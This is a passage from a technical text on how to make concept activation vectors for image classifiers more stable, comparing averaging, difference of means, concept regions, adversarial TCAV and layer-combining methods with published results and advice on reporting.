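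Whether 74% is enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a real effect is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary check, an inspector should investigate whenever the probability is above 10%. If a false statement in a safety report does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the inspector should include a statement only when it is at least 80% likely to be true. At 74%, the inspector should investigate the image further but not yet report that the concept influenced the decision.

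The probability reflects only variation from extracting the concept vector, with the network, the image and the pools of examples held fixed. It can therefore be close to 100% even when the vector represents grass instead of stripes, or when the effect disappears after the network is retrained.

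## What makes concept vectors more stable, and at what cost?

An analyst can make a concept vector more stable by averaging several fits, changing the fitting method, or combining several layers. Like larger reference sets and pooling, most of these remedies reduce extraction variation. None can make results agree across retrained networks that really use a concept differently. With some remedies, the more repeatable vector may also detect the concept less well or represent something else.

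### Averaging several fits

Rabold and colleagues averaged the vectors from their repeated fits. They scaled each vector to length 1 first, because a longer vector would otherwise have more influence on the average. Let $u_i$ be the scaled vector of run $i$, and let its boundary cross the line along $u_i$ at the point $b_iu_i$. For $R$ runs, the averaged vector and its offset are

$$v=\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}u_i,\qquad b=\frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\cdot\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}b_i .$$

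For any image, the averaged classifier's output is the mean of the $R$ single classifiers' outputs. On collages of faces, it found eyes, mouths and noses as accurately as a typical single run, or slightly more so.

The average had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the single runs for noses and mouths in AlexNet, but only 0.80 for eyes in VGG16. These figures make the runs look more alike than they are, since every run is part of the average. If the mean cosine between the average and the runs is $r$, the mean cosine between pairs of runs is

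$$\frac{Rr^2-1}{R-1}.$$

If all 15 runs went into the average, this gives a cosine similarity between two single fits of 0.92 for the AlexNet concepts and 0.62 for eyes in VGG16. Two single fits for eyes would then be about 52 degrees apart.

Averaging can help a lot in such a case. Suppose the vectors from any two runs have a cosine of 0.6, which implies a noise variance of about 0.67 for a signal of length 1. Averaging 15 independent runs divides this variance by 15, to 0.044. Two such averages, each from its own 15 runs, should then have a cosine of 1/1.044, or about 0.96, which reduces the angle from 53 to 17 degrees.

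The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they rarely are. In Rabold and colleagues' cross-validation, any two fits shared at least three quarters of their training images. Suppose the choice of concept examples adds a noise variance of 0.3 that is shared by all 15 of an analyst's runs. If two analysts each collected their own examples, their averaged vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.74, and no number of extra runs would raise it above 0.77. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that every run shares.

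For difference of means, averaging the vectors from several fits has no benefit beyond that of using a larger reference set. If 15 fits use the same concept examples and separate sets of 50 reference images, the average of their unscaled vectors is exactly the vector from one fit on all 750 reference images. Averaging is more useful for an SVM or a fit with the Dice loss, because the optimiser also adds noise.

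Averaging can also hide disagreement between runs. If half the runs find one direction and half find a perpendicular one, the average lies 45 degrees from both. Checking the pairwise cosines before averaging can reveal this. Averaging vectors from retrained networks is not meaningful, because the networks' channels do not correspond.

### Replacing the classifier with a difference of means

Pahde and colleagues reverse the usual regression. A classifier predicts the concept label from all the activations together, whereas their pattern-based vector predicts the activations from the label:

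$$\min_{v,c}\sum_i\lVert a_i-y_iv-c\rVert^2 .$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector. The solution treats each channel separately, so a channel gets a large weight only if its own activation changes with the concept, not merely because it helps cancel brightness in another channel. With yes-or-no labels, the solution points in the same direction as the difference of means.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes concept vectors by subtracting the mean of all the images. These vectors have the same direction as pattern-based vectors, so the paper's evidence on stability applies to both.

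Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted full vectors for the texture concepts in Broden. They repeated the fit 30 times for each concept, keeping the same 60 concept images and drawing 60 new reference images each time. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, difference of means and the SVM both classified 98% of held-out images correctly. But the mean cosine similarity between vectors from different runs was 0.82 for difference of means and 0.19 for the SVM. The next table gives averages over several layers from a smaller comparison that included other fitting methods.

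| Network | Measure | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Ridge regression | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Cosine between runs | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ResNet50 | Accuracy | 89% | 92% | 93% | 87% |
| Inception-v3 | Cosine between runs | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Inception-v3 | Accuracy | 95% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | Cosine between runs | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
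| ConvNeXt-XXL | Accuracy | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

Difference of means was the most repeatable method in every network, and the methods' accuracies were fairly close. It was also much faster, taking about 1 second per vector in ResNet50 compared with 135 seconds for the SVM. On census data, Wenkmann and Garreau likewise found that it gave the lowest variance for any given computing time.

The cosines overstate how well two analysts would agree, because all 30 runs used the same concept images. If the activations of the concept and reference images are equally spread out, a cosine of $c$ in this design corresponds to $2c-1$ when each run draws new images for both sets. For ResNet50, 0.79 becomes 0.58, or about 54 degrees. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the activations of concept images are more compact than those of random photographs, in which case the cosine would fall less.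 The correction applies only to difference of means, so we can't use it to work out how much the gap between that method and the other fits would narrow.

This crude method does well because it ignores how the channels vary together, which introduces an error that is repeatable between runs. Fisher's discriminant, a more complete alternative, takes this joint variation into account, but with hundreds of thousands of activations and 120 images, its estimate of the variation is mostly noise. In ResNet50, its vectors had a mean cosine of only 0.08 between runs, and its accuracy was 72%.

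That error can be large. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, suppose stripes raise channel 1 by 2 and the brightness shared by both channels has a standard deviation of 3. Each channel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Difference of means tends towards (1, 0), the true direction, but this vector sorts only 63% of images correctly because the variation in brightness is larger than the effect of stripes. The vector (1, −1) cancels the brightness and sorts 92% correctly, although it is 45 degrees from the true direction.

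Schmalwasser and colleagues found a real case of this size in a vision transformer, where the SVM was 95% accurate and difference of means was 55% accurate. The accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the vectors, and difference of means was the better method in most of these. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier vectors where detection matters more than direction, for example in a concept bottleneck. An analyst who needs both can fit one vector to detect stripes and another to measure their effect.

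### Regions instead of vectors

Both kinds of fit assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Suppose striped animals have activations near (4, 0), striped fabrics near (−4, 0), and reference images near (0, 0). The striped images and the reference images then have the same mean, (0, 0). The difference between the sample means is only noise, so two runs give unrelated vectors even though the layer separates the three groups perfectly.

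Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, drop this assumption. They represent a concept by a region of the activation space, which they find with a kernel SVM. A common version computes

$$f(a)=\sum_i c_iy_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2}+b,$$

where the weights $c_i$ are zero or positive and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. An image counts as striped if $f(a)$ is positive, which can happen near either group. The formula uses only distances, so reordering the channels or rotating the space changes nothing.

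Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions match human annotations better than vectors do, and that the resulting explanations withstand adversarial perturbations and changes of background in test images. Wenkmann and Garreau measured a different property, repeatability with new examples, and found that the variance of regions also falls roughly as $1/N$. However, the computing time for regions grows with the square of $N$, so doubling the reference set makes a region take about four times as long to compute, while a vector takes twice as long.

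A region also has no single direction that the analyst can add to or remove from the activations. The analyst can compute the gradient of $f$ at each image, but it differs between images. When the groups are easy to name, it is simpler to fit a separate vector for each, such as "striped animals" and "striped fabrics".

### Fitting on perturbed examples

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, made an early attempt to stabilise the vectors by changing the images before the fit. They shift every concept and reference example slightly, in the direction that raises the score of the class the network already predicts:

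$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x h_k(x)\bigr).$$

Here $h_k$ is the score of that class, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift. The two sets usually belong to different classes, so the shift should widen the gap between them for the classifier. The method then averages ten linear fits.

They tested it with 50 seeds on networks fine-tuned to recognise 20 ImageNet classes. They measured recall, for example the share of shark images that the vector for "fins" found. The standard deviations below are in percentage points. The fifth column is the ordinary standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, which is what the standard deviation would be after averaging ten independent values.

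| Network and concept | Mean recall, ordinary | Mean recall, adversarial | Standard deviation, ordinary | The same divided by √10 | Standard deviation, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18% | 77% | 11.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| VGG16, tail | 52% | 81% | 20.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| VGG16, fur | 43% | 56% | 10.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| ResNet18, fins | 44% | 62% | 19.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| ResNet18, tail | 67% | 77% | 14.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
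| ResNet18, fur | 56% | 72% | 17.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| AlexNet, fins | 37% | 65% | 22.2 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet, tail | 42% | 60% | 14.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

(The published figures for fur in AlexNet are identical to those for VGG16, probably through a copying error.)

The fifth and sixth columns are very close, so averaging alone could explain most of the gain in stability. The comparison is rough, because recall does not change in proportion to the vector. Fitting ten ordinary vectors and averaging them would have shown how much of the gain comes from averaging.

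Averaging may also explain some of the higher recall, but the perturbation probably contributes. However, the perturbation may make the vector represent "shark" instead of "fins", because most pictures of fins show sharks and it makes these pictures more shark-like to the network. Such a vector would score higher on a test that counts shark images.

Soni and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces the reference activations with directions at right angles to the concept activations. In seven of the eight cases above, this variant's recall varied more between seeds than the simpler adversarial method's did.

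In a separate test, they perturbed the test images until the network misclassified them. The perturbed images stayed closer to the adversarial vectors than to ordinary ones. Distance here is the inverse of the sensitivity, so it falls as a vector gets longer, and the comparison is fair only between vectors of equal length. The result appears only as a plot, which does not show how many images kept their concept label.

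### Combining layers

Averaging cannot remove contradictions between layers, because their activation spaces differ. *GCAV* (2025) therefore also trains autoencoders, which compress the concept vectors from all layers to the same size. A second trained component aligns vectors that represent the same concept, and a third merges them into one global vector. Decoders then convert the global vector into a vector for each layer, which the analyst uses to compute TCAV scores as usual.

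The training loss of the last component penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores. In one test, with the concept "human" and the class "groom", the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.175 to 0.056. But the component is trained to produce this agreement, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the scores are correct. Nicolson and colleagues showed that vectors in different layers can test different versions of a concept, so forcing their scores to agree may hide a real difference. The extra components also have random starting weights, which could add variation to the extracted vectors.

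A second term in the loss keeps the decoded vectors close to the original ones. When the researchers removed it, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer. The scores were then almost identical across layers, but they no longer contained any information about the concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau, writing in 2026, still list methods that build stability into the vectors and scores as future work.

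### Stable but wrong

A method can make concept vectors more consistent across runs while making them less accurate. In the extreme case, a program that returns the same arbitrary vector on every run has a perfect consistency of 1. A milder version of this fault can easily go unnoticed. Suppose unit vectors from different runs have a mutual cosine of 0.6, and the method adds the same vector of length 2 to each of them, at right angles to them all. The cosine between runs rises to (0.6 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.92, but each vector's cosine with the concept direction falls from 0.77 to 0.35.

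An analyst could add such a component by accident, for instance by using the mean of the concept examples without subtracting a reference mean. Every vector would then contain the activations that all images share. The shared starting point of the archetypal SAEs raised agreement between runs in a similar way.

Testing separability on held-out images catches some of these errors. But as the previous section showed, it misses a component of the concept vector along which the images hardly vary, even if that component changes the concept sensitivity. Testing a remedy therefore also requires changing the network or its activations and measuring the effect.

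Pahde and colleagues ran such a test on networks that had learned to rely on a planted or accidental feature. They fine-tuned each network with an extra loss, the square of the concept sensitivity, to reduce its reliance on the feature. If the vector represents the feature correctly, the network should become more accurate on images that all contain the feature. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on images without the feature, followed by the accuracy with the feature in every image.

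| Network and feature | No correction | SVM vector | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, timestamp on skin photographs | 84% / 54% | 82% / 59% | 76% / 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness of hand X-rays | 76% / 48% | 74% / 73% | 75% / 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness of hand X-rays | 79% / 46% | 79% / 50% | 74% / 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aids on skin photographs | 87% / 82% | 87% / 82% | 84% / 79% |

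Difference of means removed much more of the dependence on the timestamp, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 8 percentage points. With band-aids, it made the network slightly worse on both sets. Pahde and colleagues suggest that band-aids had little influence on this network already, and note that their automatic method for pasting band-aids into test images is error-prone. In VGG16, difference of means gave the best accuracy on images with the feature and hardly affected the others. Overall, it is the better choice for this use, but not in every network.

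They also computed TCAV scores for synthetic birds whose class depends on a single body part, and reported each score's distance from 0.5. Difference of means reached the maximum distance in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier vectors did not. In ResNet18, all the methods reached it. On this measure, a score of 0, which would mean that a bird's defining wing counts against its class, gives the same result as a score of 1. Reporting whether scores were above or below 0.5 would make the test stricter.

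### When a vector stays unstable

As with the ResNet50 and Faster R-CNN vectors earlier, the next step is to try another layer if the F1 score is low, and to use pooling or more examples if the runs disagree. Cleaner examples may also help raise a low F1 score, and difference of means may also reduce disagreement between runs. If the runs fall into distinct groups, the concept may need splitting.

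Trying many options and keeping the most stable one makes it look more stable than it is. Suppose ten layers all have a true consistency of 0.80, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten estimates will be about 0.88 on average. The analyst should choose the layer with one set of images and report the consistency measured on another.

When these changes don't help enough, the analyst can still report the spread across runs. Readers learn more from "the TCAV score was above 0.5 in 11 of 15 runs" than from "the mean score was 0.62". If the vector is stable on one network but the effect reverses after retraining, the analyst should state which version of the network the claim applies to. If the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, or the sign of the effect changes unpredictably between runs, it is better to withhold the explanation.

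How much instability is tolerable depends on what happens next:

| Use | What has to be stable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The images that score highest | Treat the result as a lead and check it by editing images |
| Editing a model | The direction, and the effect of the edit on ordinary images | Do not edit along the vector; correct the training data and retrain |
| Safety argument | The sign of the effect in the approved network, for new examples and small image changes | Leave the claim out and find other evidence |

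An engineer debugging a network can tolerate some false leads. If an unstable vector suggests that a skin cancer detector relies on rulers, the engineer can quickly check by painting the ruler out of 50 photographs and seeing whether the predictions change. A team that edits the network along the same vector takes a larger risk, because the edit affects every later prediction.

In a safety argument, withholding the explanation leaves the inspector's question unanswered. If no stable vector for "legs" exists in a pedestrian detector, the inspector can cover the legs in several hundred test images and count how many people the detector then misses. This takes more labour, reveals less about the network's inner workings, and requires the covering to look natural. But it directly measures how much the detector depends on legs, and the inspector can repeat it on every retrained version without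 fitting a vector.
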